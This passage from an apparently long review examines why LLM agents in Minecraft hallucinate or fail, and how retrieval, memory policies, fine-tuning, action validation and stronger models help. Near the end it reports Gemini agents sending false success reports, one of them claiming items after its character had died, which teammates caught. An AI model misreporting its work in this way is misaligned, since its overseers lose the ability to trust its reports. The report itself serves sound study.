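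XENON also did well in the text simulation with Phi-4-mini, an open-weight model with about 4 billion parameters. The number of possible actions mattered more than the choice of model. The agent needed about 1,400 steps to learn the recipes with three actions, but about 10,000 with 45. It has to rule out every action before it revises a recipe, which takes at least six failures with three actions and 90 with 45.

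This makes the method poorly suited to hallucinated function calls. A planner can count how often mining, crafting and smelting fail, but a model that writes programs can invent any number of function names and arguments. Stored advice such as Colle's can correct a mistaken call without a list of every alternative.

### Comparison with larger proprietary models

Lee and colleagues compared XENON with earlier Minecraft agents that ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. They took these agents' results from an earlier paper and also reran one agent, Optimus-1, with their own 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows success rates for obtaining the goal items. "Given" means that the agent received the correct recipes, and "learned" means that it used the graph from its own 400 episodes.

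| Agent | Model | Recipes | All goals (%) | Iron (%) | Gold (%) | Diamond (%) | Redstone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvis-1 | GPT-4 | Given | 38 | 36 | 7 | 8 | 16 |
| Optimus-1 | GPT-4V | Given | 43 | 46 | 8 | 11 | 25 |
| Optimus-2 | GPT-4V | Given | 45 | 53 | 9 | 13 | 28 |
| Optimus-1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Given | 34 | 22 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| XENON | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Given | 79 | 83 | 73 | 75 | 75 |
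| XENON | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Learned | 54 | 46 | 74 | 64 | 0 |

With learned recipes, XENON did better overall than the agents with larger models and correct recipes. But Optimus-2 made more of the iron items, and XENON never made a redstone item unless it received the recipes. The proprietary models are also old, so we can infer little about current ones from this comparison.

The fairest comparison is between XENON and Optimus-1 when both had the correct recipes and ran on the same small model. XENON succeeded in 79% of attempts and Optimus-1 in 34%. Optimus-1 puts the list of required items in the prompt and has the model write a complete plan. In 44% of its failed runs, the plan left out an item on that list, and in 37% it used a wrong action. XENON's program goes through the list itself and prompts the model for at most one action per item. It never left out an item, and only 2% of its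 failed runs contained a wrong action.

In a further experiment, XENON succeeded at 10% of iron goals and 26% of diamond goals with the model's guesses and the three human-written plans. With the recipes it had learned, it succeeded at 36% and 59%. Correcting actions as well raised success on iron goals to 45% but made no difference to diamond goals.

These success rates come from a modified game that places ore near the character. With the correct recipes, XENON made iron items in 24% of attempts in the unmodified game and never obtained gold or a diamond. A planner that always gave the correct plan did hardly better, with 27% for iron items and zero for gold and diamond items, because the controller could not find enough of the rarer ores.

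## What has to hold for retrieval to work

As XENON's failures in the unmodified game show, a retrieved fact repairs a failed task only if everything else the agent needs is in place. The argument for retrieval therefore rests on six premises:

1. The task fails because the model lacks a fact or has it wrong.
2. The store holds that fact, and it is true in this version of the game.
3. The agent asks for it.
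4. The retriever finds it.
5. The model follows it, even if its parametric knowledge disagrees.
6. The model can carry out the corrected plan.

### How the premises multiply

Call a failure repairable if it comes from a missing fact that the store holds. Suppose the agent asks for the fact in 80% of these cases, the retriever finds it in 90% of searches, the model follows it 80% of the time, and the corrected plan works 70% of the time. These values are only illustrative. The share of repairable failures that retrieval repairs is then

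$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \approx 0.40$$

The values do not have to be independent, because each is a share of the cases that passed the previous step. The next table shows how much the result improves if a developer perfects one step and leaves the others unchanged.

| Step made perfect | Repairable failures repaired (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Finding | 45 |
| Asking | 50 |
| Following | 50 |
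| Carrying out | 58 |

With these numbers, perfecting the retriever would help less than perfecting any other step. Retrieval as it stands repairs 40% of repairable failures, or about 20% of all failures if only half are repairable. When the agent lacks two facts for a task, it has to ask for, find and follow both, which lowers the 40% to about 23% if the two are independent.

Retrieved text can also make an agent fail tasks it would otherwise have completed. Suppose an agent fails 50 of 100 tasks without retrieval, and retrieval fixes 12 of those failures. If misleading text makes the agent fail five of the other 50 tasks, the net gain is only seven.

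### Whether a missing fact is the problem

Agents often fail even when they have all the facts. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested this by having agents answer questions by following links through a graph of facts. Accuracy fell quickly as the number of links rose. Every planning strategy did equally well when the experimenters forced a correct first step, and all of them failed when the forced step was misleading. The paper concludes that early, short-sighted choices cause most of the decline on long tasks.

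These were questions rather than games. In a game, a missing fact can itself cause a bad first choice. For example, an agent that believes a wooden pickaxe can mine iron will set off for the ore too early.

*Mars* (2024) offers more direct evidence. It changes the rules of Crafter, a small two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, so that mining stone may yield wood, for example. A GPT-4 agent played with and without the modified rules in its prompt. Its reward was roughly the number of achievements it earned, out of 22.

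| Game | Reward without the rules | Reward with the true rules |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Altered survival and crafting rules | 1.5 | 4.9 |

GPT-4 had already answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about the standard game correctly, so the rules added little to what it knew. It could not have known the altered game's rules, and its reward more than tripled when it was given them. A small open-weight model that gets most Minecraft recipes wrong is probably closer to GPT-4's position in the altered game, so retrieval is more likely to help it.

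### Whether the store is complete and true

A useful description of a game can still omit facts a player needs. *SmartPlay* (2023), a set of games for testing language models, gives its agents a text about Crafter. The text omits that a crafting table takes two wood and a furnace eight stone, so the agent has to learn this by playing. If these numbers were added to a shared store, they could be wrong for other agents, because the standard settings listed in *Mars* require only four stone for a furnace.

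Text that is accurate for one version of a game can hurt an agent's performance in another. The GPT-4 agent did worse with the standard Crafter rules than with no rules when the game's crafting dependencies had been altered. *Mars* suggests that the familiar rules made it harder for the model to reason about the unfamiliar ones.

Accurate reference material is easier to get for games than for most subjects, because a developer can take the recipes from the files of the exact version in use, as Dagan and colleagues did. But these files don't record which plans worked for a particular agent, so the agent also needs its own memory, which can fill up with the agent's mistakes.

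### Errors that agents copy from their own memory

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that agents tend to imitate the records they retrieve. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, whether or not that output was correct. If an agent copies an error from a record and then stores its new output, the error can spread to later tasks.

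The tests used agents for querying health records, driving a car and detecting network attacks, mostly running on GPT-4o mini. Each agent began with 100 to 180 records. The table shows the success rates under four policies for adding new records.

| Policy | Health records (%) | Driving (%) | Network attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
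| Add what a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Add only what matches the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, although the difference was negligible for network attacks. A language model was a good enough judge for health records but not for driving. The strict policy did best throughout. It needs the correct answers, which most agents lack, but a Minecraft agent can often do an equivalent check by looking for the item in its inventory.

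*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) examines what an agent should store. It tests three recent open-weight models on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments and online shopping. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task, records of past runs raised the success rate from about 41% to 53.5%, while rules that the model had inferred from those runs raised it only to 49.0%.

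In some cases, memory made the agent worse. Llama 4 Scout's success rate on the science tasks fell from 9.4% without memory to 7.2% with both records and rules. In another comparison, the agent wrote guidance for each task and either discarded it afterwards or kept it for later tasks. Llama 4 Scout succeeded in 54.7% of the household tasks when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it kept it. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded in 96.0% when it discarded the guidance and 92.7% when it kept it.

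Deleting a false rule may not be enough, because the model may infer it again from the agent's records of what it did while following the rule. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this error reproduction. They found that rules associated with low success tended to have descendants that were also associated with low success, but they did not report how many rules they compared, so this is weak evidence that one caused the other.

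### Stores that other people can edit

Someone may also plant errors in a public wiki or a shared skill library. A model can't reliably recognise them from the text, since a false recipe can look exactly like a true one.

An agent can check an entry before relying on it by comparing a recipe with the game's files or running a program in a separate test world. These checks catch false recipes and invented functions, but they may miss a program that crafts the right item and also throws away the player's tools, unless the test compares the whole inventory before and after. The developer has to repeat the check whenever the entry or the game changes.

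### Whether the agent asks

A model that is confident in a false recipe may not look up the correct one. In Plancraft, Qwen3 30B rarely searched, and it searched even less, only 0.15 times per run, when it could also declare a task impossible.

The usual solution is a program that searches for every item in the model's plan. However, if the plan omits a required furnace, the program won't search for one. Tracing a dependency graph avoids this problem for recipes, but there is no such graph for finding the Mineflayer functions an agent has overlooked.

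If the model invents an item, such as an "iron rivet", a search by exact name finds nothing, but a similarity search still returns the closest entries, perhaps the recipe for iron nuggets. The model may treat this as confirmation that rivets exist. A developer can reduce the risk by returning only entries above a minimum similarity.

### Whether the retriever finds enough

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes text that is merely relevant from text that is sufficient, meaning it contains enough information to support a plausible answer to the question. For a player making an iron pickaxe from scratch, the pickaxe and ingot recipes are relevant but not sufficient without the furnace recipe. Sufficient text can still be false, so a game agent also needs the text to be true.

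They tested the idea on general-knowledge questions, not games. Even in standard test sets, the text was often insufficient. It was sufficient for 77% of questions in FreshQA, where people had chosen the web pages, but for only 45% in MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. The next table shows results for 115 difficult questions that people had labelled. "Declined" means the model did not answer.

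| Model | Sufficient text: correct (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong (%) | Insufficient text: correct (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |

The four models tested are now old, and only Gemma is open-weight. It gave wrong answers to a quarter of the questions even when the text it was given was enough to answer them.

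Retrieved text also made models more willing to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without it and 52% with it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that Gemma's wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no text to 66.1% with insufficient text. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the first figure covers all the questions, while the second covers only those for which retrieval fell short, which may be harder. Still, a small model that might have declined to answer can become confidently wrong after reading a page on the right topic.

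Retrieving more text does not always help. In the household tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 86.0% of the time when the agent retrieved at most one past record, 96.0% with five and 91.3% with ten. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou suggest that success dropped after five because the extra records were less relevant, though they did not test this. Wrong documentation also misled the models that Jain and colleagues tested.

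Long passages may be especially difficult for smaller models. Given up to 6,000 tokens of text with enough information to answer the question, Gemma correctly answered only 28% of FreshQA questions and 23% of MuSiQue questions. It reached 64% on HotPotQA, which also often requires several facts, and Joren and colleagues attribute the higher score to the shorter text. A Minecraft recipe takes up one line, so recipes should be easier to use than web pages.

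An agent can also check whether it has enough text before it answers. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a system that breaks a question into parts and keeps searching until the text is sufficient. A language model has to judge this for ordinary questions, and the best one that Joren and colleagues tested was right 93% of the time. For recipes, a simple program can check that every item in the plan has an entry.

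### Whether the model follows the text

Augenstein (2026) notes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that models often ignore text that conflicts with what they learned in training. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) measured this with five small open-weight models and the proprietary GPT-5.2. They first established what each model believed, then gave it passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model believed that an asteroid impact had caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction might attribute them to the planet's gravity, and an absurd one might attribute them to a dance party.

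When told to answer only from the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its belief. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with its belief.

The opposite instruction, to ignore the passage and answer from the model's own knowledge, also failed. Under it, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with the model's knowledge, 71.8% when the passage was absurd, and 33.7% when it was a plausible contradiction. A plausible false recipe that calls for six cobblestone is therefore probably more dangerous than an absurd one that calls for wool.

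Conflict between the passage and the model's own knowledge mattered little when the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage. Repeating the passage made models rely on it more, which helped when the passage was supposed to decide the answer and hurt otherwise. Making a model rely more on retrieved text therefore makes it more vulnerable to false entries.

The results from Crafter suggest that similar conflicts occur in games. With the true rules in its prompt, the GPT-4 agent earned a reward of 4.9 in the altered game, compared with 7.9 in the standard one. The reward of DreamerV3, which learned each game through a million steps of practice, fell only from 11.5 to 9.6, so the altered game's difficulty may not fully explain GPT-4's lower reward. *Mars* concludes that GPT-4 had trouble applying rules that contradict common sense.

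In Minecraft, a program can avoid much of this problem by reading the recipe itself, as XENON's does. This works for structured facts such as recipes, but not for advice in ordinary language.

### Whether the model can carry out the plan

A model may state the right action and then take a different one, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested Gemma 2 27B on repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs. The model had to use a standard method that scores each option by its average payoff so far, plus a bonus for rarely tried options. Gemma's calculations identified the best option 89% of the time, but it often chose a different one.

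In *VideoGameBench* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, wrote that it should leave the room through the door and noted that the door was to the character's lower left. It then pressed "down" repeatedly and never reached the door. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a related problem in the open-weight models Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, which did not reliably turn their beliefs about a game into the best move. The games included a simplified form of poker.

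Poor vision can also make a correct recipe useless, because the recipe doesn't tell the model which inventory slot holds each ingredient. Without search, Gemma 3 27B completed 12% of Plancraft tasks when it received the inventory as text and none when it received an image of the screen.

The best response to this evidence is to leave less of the execution to the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a model can write an algorithm and let an ordinary interpreter run it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) matched different kinds of plans with programs designed to carry them out. Success in ALFWorld rose from 48% to 92%, but on a test of repairing real software it rose only from 36% to 44%. A better executor can make retrieved facts much more useful, but the gain depends on the task.

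### Where the gains come from

Retrieval can improve an agent's performance without reducing its false claims. Joren and colleagues show this with Mistral 7B by counting its correct, declined and wrong answers separately.

| Questions | Retrieval | Correct (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | No | 6.6 | 29.8 | 63.6 |
| MuSiQue | Yes | 28.8 | 11.8 | 59.4 |
| HotPotQA | No | 32.0 | 7.6 | 60.4 |
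| HotPotQA | Yes | 46.6 | 9.2 | 44.2 |

On MuSiQue, correct answers rose by 22 percentage points, but wrong answers fell by only 4, and the share of questions the model declined fell by 18. On HotPotQA, wrong answers fell by 16 points, slightly more than correct answers rose. A study that reported only correct answers would have missed this difference.

Text can also help without containing the missing fact. Models answered some questions wrongly with no text but correctly with insufficient text. In some cases, the text clarified an ambiguous question or supplied part of the answer.

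In a game, there are at least three other ways for retrieval to help:

- **Worked examples.** A record of a past run shows the model how to act, as well as what is true. This may explain much of the benefit of stored runs in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Colle's advice to write simpler programs may have helped in the same way.
- **A shorter search.** An agent might eventually find the right recipe by trial and error. Retrieval lets it succeed before it runs out of steps.
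- **A cleaner format.** Documentation can show a model how to call a function it already knows, just as Plancraft's recipes show where to put the ingredients.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Existing studies contain parts of the necessary experiment. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested Qwen3-Coder-Next on 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. It succeeded in 23% of them with no skills, 40% with correct skills and 20% with incorrect skills. The correct skills added about five successes, while the incorrect ones removed about one, which could easily be chance. *Mars* compared true rules with rules that were false for the game being played. Neither experiment counted fabrications or tested irrelevant text of the same length and format as the skills or rules.

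A fuller experiment would run the same open-weight model from the same saved games under four conditions: no retrieved text, the true entry, a true entry about an unrelated item, and a false entry that combines real ingredients incorrectly. The three entries would have the same length and layout. In every run, the researcher would check the model's plan against the game's files and record any false claims and whether the run succeeded. The following invented figures show what the results might look like.

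| Retrieved text | Runs with a false claim (%) | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 |
| Irrelevant | 60 | 40 |
| True | 20 | 55 |
| False | 85 | 15 |

In this example, true text raises success by 25 percentage points. Irrelevant text raises it by 10 without reducing false claims, so 10 points of the gain probably come from the format or from having an example to imitate. The other 15 depend on the entry's content, since false text does not work as well as true text.

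Some of those 15 points could still come from retrieval shortening the search. To test this, the researcher could repeat the experiment with a much higher step limit. If the agent without retrieval then caught up, it could have found the facts it needed on its own, given more time.

The researcher would also have to separate failures to use the text from failures caused by the text itself. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), which studies agents that manage stock, argues that the reference player in such a test must have exactly the same information as the agent. A player with extra information would outperform the agent both when the agent didn't know something and when it knew but failed to act. For Minecraft, the test could use a version of the game with altered recipes that the model can't have memorised, and the reference could be a simple planning program that receives only the retrieved text. If the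 program succeeds with the true entry and the model fails, the model had enough information but didn't use it properly.

The experiment would need many more than 30 tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 30% to 40%, a researcher needs roughly 350 independent runs for each kind of text. That would be slow in the full game but practical in a text simulation such as MC-TextWorld, which also rules out controller failures.

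## Fine-tuning, automatic checks and stronger models

Retrieval changes a model's input but not its weights. A developer could instead train the model on facts about the game, use a program to reject impossible actions before they run, or pay for a stronger model.

### MineMA and its skill library

In *Odyssey* (2024), Liu, Li and colleagues trained open-weight models on the contents of two Minecraft wikis. They used GPT-3.5 to turn the wiki pages into 390,317 training entries, mostly questions with answers as short as "false" or as long as several sentences. They then fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 3 with LoRA, which Colle also used, and called the results MineMA-8B and MineMA-70B. Training took one graphics card for the smaller model and four for the larger.

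They tested the models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, 1,050 on general themes and 2,083 on topics from the wiki. The table shows the versions of MineMA that later played the game.

| Model | General questions (%) | Wiki questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.1 | 54.4 |
| MineMA-8B | 63.0 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.4 | 72.5 |
| MineMA-70B | 78.1 | 73.0 |

Training helped the 8B model on wiki questions but made little difference elsewhere. The untrained 70B model still beat the trained 8B model by at least ten points on both sets. GPT-4 wrote the questions and the answer key from lists of keywords, so some answers in the key may be hallucinated.

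The agent also has a library of prewritten programs, with 40 basic functions on top of Mineflayer and 183 longer programs with names such as `mineDiamond`. The longer programs meet their own requirements, so `mineDiamond` first runs `craftIronPickaxe` if the character has no iron pickaxe. The model names a subgoal, the agent retrieves the five programs with the most similar descriptions, and the model picks one. The model therefore doesn't need to know the intermediate recipes or write any code. In a test of the library on its own, the diamond program succeeded in all 120 runs within 15 minutes.

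The main test had 13 tasks. In most of them, the agent had to choose weapons and armour, make them, and defeat one or more monsters. These are the totals over all the tasks.

| Agent | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Odyssey with Llama 3 8B | 43 of 104 | 41% |
| Odyssey with MineMA-8B | 72 of 104 | 69% |
| Voyager with GPT-4o mini | 24 of 39 | 62% |

Both Odyssey agents used the same library, so the gain from 41% to 69% comes from training. MineMA did better than the other agent on 12 of the 13 tasks and equally well on the remaining one, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. MineMA's lead over Voyager could easily be due to chance.

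What the training taught the model is less clear. Its quiz scores rose by only two to eight points, and the library already supplied the recipes. It may have become better at choosing equipment, or at formatting its answers as the agent expects. Liu, Li and colleagues did not count false claims, so the result does not show that training reduced them.

The MineMA-8B agent also ran without the library in a test of free exploration. The model had to write its own programs, as Voyager's does, and was largely unable to produce code that ran. Its training entries were about the game rather than Mineflayer, so they gave it little help with functions and arguments.

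With the library of prewritten programs, by contrast, even a Llama with 1 billion parameters and no fine-tuning won 7 of 24 fights against a single zombie, spider or skeleton. This is a modest achievement, since a wooden sword can be enough for such a fight. But models of that size never made a crafting table in Orak, where they had to write code. For small models, prewritten programs seem to matter more than training on facts.

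Liu, Li and colleagues write in their conclusion that open-weight models are still prone to hallucination, which lowers the agent's performance. They name retrieval-augmented generation as their next step.

### STEVE

In *See and Think*, Zhao, Chai and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 for an agent called STEVE, which is unrelated to the STEVE-1 controller. They used about 20,000 question-answer pairs from the Minecraft wiki and Reddit, and kept 1,000 for testing. In a second stage, the model played in a simulation and learned to reproduce GPT-4's output for the same input.

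GPT-4, Claude 2 and human raters then scored the models' answers to the test questions from 0 to 10. The first column averages the scores across the three kinds of rater. The second gives only the human scores, which come from Zhao and colleagues' supplement.

| Model | Average score | Human raters only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.56 | 5.62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.89 | 6.14 |
| STEVE-7B | 7.94 | 7.16 |
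| STEVE-13B | 8.12 | 7.41 |
| GPT-4 | 8.04 | 7.32 |

Both trained models scored much higher than the original models, and STEVE-13B matched GPT-4. But the test favoured the STEVE models because GPT-3.5 had produced the training and test answers in the same way, so they had also learned the style of the reference answers. A lower score does not necessarily mean more false claims, because the raters also considered relevance and detail.

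In the game, STEVE-13B writes steps in ordinary language, and the agent matches each step to one of 210 prewritten programs. With STEVE-13B, the agent made diamond tools in all three runs, after 106 rounds of prompting on average. With GPT-4, it also succeeded three times, after 89 rounds on average. A trained 13-billion-parameter model could therefore perform nearly as well as GPT-4 in this agent.

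Zhao and colleagues did not run the agent on untrained Llama 2, so this result does not show how much the training and the library each contributed. They did notice that the agent performed worse with a more basic library. They acknowledge in the supplement that fine-tuning may reduce the model's performance in unfamiliar situations.

### Training compared with retrieval

Fine-tuning helped small models in Odyssey and Plancraft, but Colle's two fine-tuned models never collected a block of dirt. Colle's models may have failed because they had to write Mineflayer code, while the others moved items on a crafting screen or chose from ready-made programs. This is only a guess, since the studies also used different models.

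Training has some advantages over retrieval. The agent doesn't have to search, the facts take up no space in the prompt, and the model can use them even when it wouldn't have searched for them.

The main drawback of fine-tuning is that the facts are hard to change. When Minecraft 1.21.9 changed the recipe for copper trapdoors, the developer of a recipe store only had to replace one entry, while the developer of a fine-tuned model would have to retrain it and could not be sure that the old recipe was gone. MineMA's training data may make this worse. Liu, Li and colleagues removed the wiki's pages and sections on the game's history, so the model may have learned recipes without learning which versions they belong to.

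Of these studies, only *Plancraft* tested training and retrieval on the same model, and the trained model hardly ever searched. Neither *Odyssey* nor *See and Think* compared its trained model with an untrained one that could look up the same wiki pages. That comparison would show whether training improves on retrieval enough to justify the effort.

### Rejecting an action before it runs

A program can catch many hallucinations by comparing the model's output with lists of what exists. The developer takes the items and recipes from the game's files and the functions from the library. Before each action, the program checks that every name is on a list, that the recipe is right and that the character has the ingredients.

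Suppose the goal is to get a diamond in version 1.20 of the game. The character is standing at a crafting table with three iron ingots and three sticks. These are some actions the model might propose.

| Proposed action | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Craft a copper pickaxe | Rejected: no such item in this version |
| Call `bot.makeFurnace()` | Rejected: no such function |
| Craft an iron pickaxe from 2 ingots and 2 sticks | Rejected: wrong recipe |
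| Craft an iron chestplate from 8 ingots | Rejected: not enough ingots |
| Craft an iron sword from 2 ingots and 1 stick | Accepted |

The last action is the worst choice in the table. The sword is a real item, its recipe is correct and the character can make it. But making it leaves only one ingot, and the pickaxe needed for the diamond takes three. The lists contain nothing about the goal, so the check cannot detect the mistake. A program would have to plan the whole task to detect it.

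Rejecting invented answers also leaves a larger proportion of the other errors. Suppose a model's answer is right with probability *c* and invented with probability *h*, and otherwise names something real but wrong. If the agent rejects every invented answer and asks again until one passes, and each answer is a fresh draw, the chance that the accepted answer is right is

$$\frac{c}{1 - h}$$

With *c* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.3, the check raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.71. It also raises the chance of a real but wrong answer, from 0.20 to 0.29. If the model's errors are persistent, it may repeat the invented answer indefinitely, in which case the check saves only the time and materials that the action would have wasted.

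The errors that Lee and colleagues found in their 7-billion-parameter model were mostly wrong recipes for real items, so a list of item names would have caught few of them. A program with a list of recipes can catch these errors and give the model the correct recipe. This check is a form of retrieval that works whether or not the model asks for help.

Because developers of open-weight models control how the model selects each token, they can also give every invalid name a probability of zero, so that the model can only write names on the list. This guarantees that any item it names exists, but where the model would have invented an item, it may instead name a real one that is wrong.

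*Odyssey* offers indirect evidence from Minecraft. In a second set of tasks, Liu, Li and colleagues switched off the programs' automatic preparation. For example, a program for hoeing farmland could report that there was no hoe in the inventory, but the model had to plan to craft one. The table separates the four tasks that the paper describes as two-step, such as crafting shears and then shearing a sheep, from the other four.

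| Model | Two-step tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MineMA-8B | 6 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| MineMA-70B | 11 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-4o | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

A small model apparently cannot always finish a task even when it is told what is missing. This is weak evidence about the check, because the two-step tasks may have been harder in other ways, and the study did not repeat them with the automatic preparation switched on.

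### Four Gemini agents and the Ender Dragon

A stronger model may invent less and can recover better from its mistakes. Faldor and colleagues gave their four Gemini 4 Argon agents the standard Mineflayer library and a route-finding plugin, but no strategy and none of the ready-made functions listed in Voyager's prompt. The agents started with nothing in a random world and had to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. They succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

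The agents had a web search tool, and their instructions gave the location of Mineflayer's documentation. However, none of their programs contacted the web, and they never mentioned a web source in their chat. They seem to have relied mainly on parametric knowledge and on what they learned as they played.

About 610 of the programs (22%) still ended in an error. Faldor and colleagues do not sort these errors by cause, so we cannot tell from this figure how often the model invented a function.

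The four agents shared a memory, so each could use solutions the others had found. Nineteen minutes into the run, one of them warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting and explained how to avoid it. All four agents then used a helper function with the fix, in 655 programs altogether. Another helper, which stopped leftover code from programs that had run out of time, appeared in 1,519. The agents also recorded the locations of chests, portals and dangers. These notes resemble Colle's stored advice, but the agents wrote them without human help.

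The agents also caught some false reports of success. One program falsely reported a success, and the agent that wrote it retracted the message two minutes later, blaming an "unguarded script branch". Another agent reported returning with twelve blaze powder, an ingredient they needed, one second after its character had burned to death. A teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. In the experiments of Lică and colleagues, pairs of small models tended to reinforce each other's false beliefs. The second case here shows that agents running the same model can also correct each other, but neither case shows how many false claims they missed.

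Some of the necessary facts were not in any reference work. To reach the dragon, the agents had to find an underground stronghold, whose location differs from world to world. A thrown Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest one. One agent threw two eyes from different places and recorded each direction. If **p**₁ and **p**₂ are the starting points and **u**₁ and **u**₂ the directions, the stronghold should lie where the two lines cross:

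$$\mathbf{p}_1 + t_1 \mathbf{u}_1 = \mathbf{p}_2 + t_2 \mathbf{u}_2$$

The first throw started at (17.5, −164.5) in the direction (0.324, −0.946). The agent's program solved the equation and calculated that the crossing was about 1,280 blocks along that line, at (432, −1376). The portal room was at (463, −1406), 43 blocks from that point.

The agents may have lost many hours in the dragon fight because they didn't know that ten crystals on tall pillars heal the dragon, which any guide to the fight explains. They lit the portal to the dragon's dimension after 13 hours and 17 minutes, but did not start to deal with the crystals until about 21 hours into the run. One agent then pointed out that the crystals kept restoring the dragon to full health, and worked out how to destroy them without a pickaxe by climbing a column of dirt beside each pillar. The dragon died 39 minutes after the last crystal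 was destroyed.

The model may already have contained information about the crystals without acting on it. A wiki page on the dragon might have shortened the fight, but only if one agent had looked for the page and the others had followed its advice.

Through Mineflayer, the agents could detect blocks hidden behind rock and read the dragon's internal state, which a human player cannot do. They also played on Easy difficulty. Faldor and colleagues describe only one run, and did not repeat it without the shared memory or the documentation, or with a weaker model. The run shows that a strong proprietary model can finish the game without a recipe store or prewritten skills, but not how much the model, the notes and the teamwork each contributed.

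They mention two other recent victories over the dragon, by community projects that gave their agents more help or an easier game. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent used 37 ready-made Minecraft tools on Normal difficulty. In the other, the agent played a fixed world on Peaceful difficulty.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a less successful run. Tom's Hardware reports in *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* that it got further than any other AI system in a 141-hour test but spent several hours growing potatoes after a creeper, an exploding monster, blew up its character.

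### Open-weight models in 2026

*MineExplorer* recently compared open-weight and proprietary models that play directly from images. The table shows the six open-weight entries below three proprietary models. Two of the Qwen entries are versions that reason before they answer.

| Model | One-step tasks (%) | Longer tasks (%) | All tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78 | 24 | 41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74 | 20 | 37 |
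| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 4 | 12 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 27 | 3 | 11 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 27 | 2 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28 | 1 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 27 | 2 | 10 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, reasoning | 27 | 1 | 9 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B, reasoning | 22 | 1 | 8 |

These six entries ranked last among the 18 tested. They completed about a quarter of the one-step tasks and almost none of the longer ones, with one success between them on the 154 four-step tasks. Qwen3-VL did no better at a larger size or with reasoning.

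Even the one-step successes were mostly very short. When Qwen3-VL 235B completed a task, it took 11 steps on average, or about one second of play. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 73 steps because it could also finish tasks that required more moves.

Claude Opus 4.6 may have a slight advantage on the benchmark, because the benchmark's developers used it to build the tasks and to produce the runs that human reviewers watched when removing faulty tasks. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well, so this advantage can't explain the gap between the best proprietary models and the open-weight ones.

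These results do not show whether open-weight models would still score zero in Orak's Minecraft test. That test required models to write Mineflayer code from text and relied on the crafting recipes that *MineExplorer* tries to exclude. *MineExplorer* also left out small models and text-only models, so it did not test the current equivalents of most models that scored zero in Orak. Of its open-weight models, only Kimi K2.6 dates from 2026.

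Even in 2025, the scores of zero applied only to models of up to 72 billion parameters that had to write their own programs, not to the much larger DeepSeek-R1 or to small planners such as XENON's. Rerunning Orak's test with current models of up to 72 billion parameters would show whether models of this size have improved.
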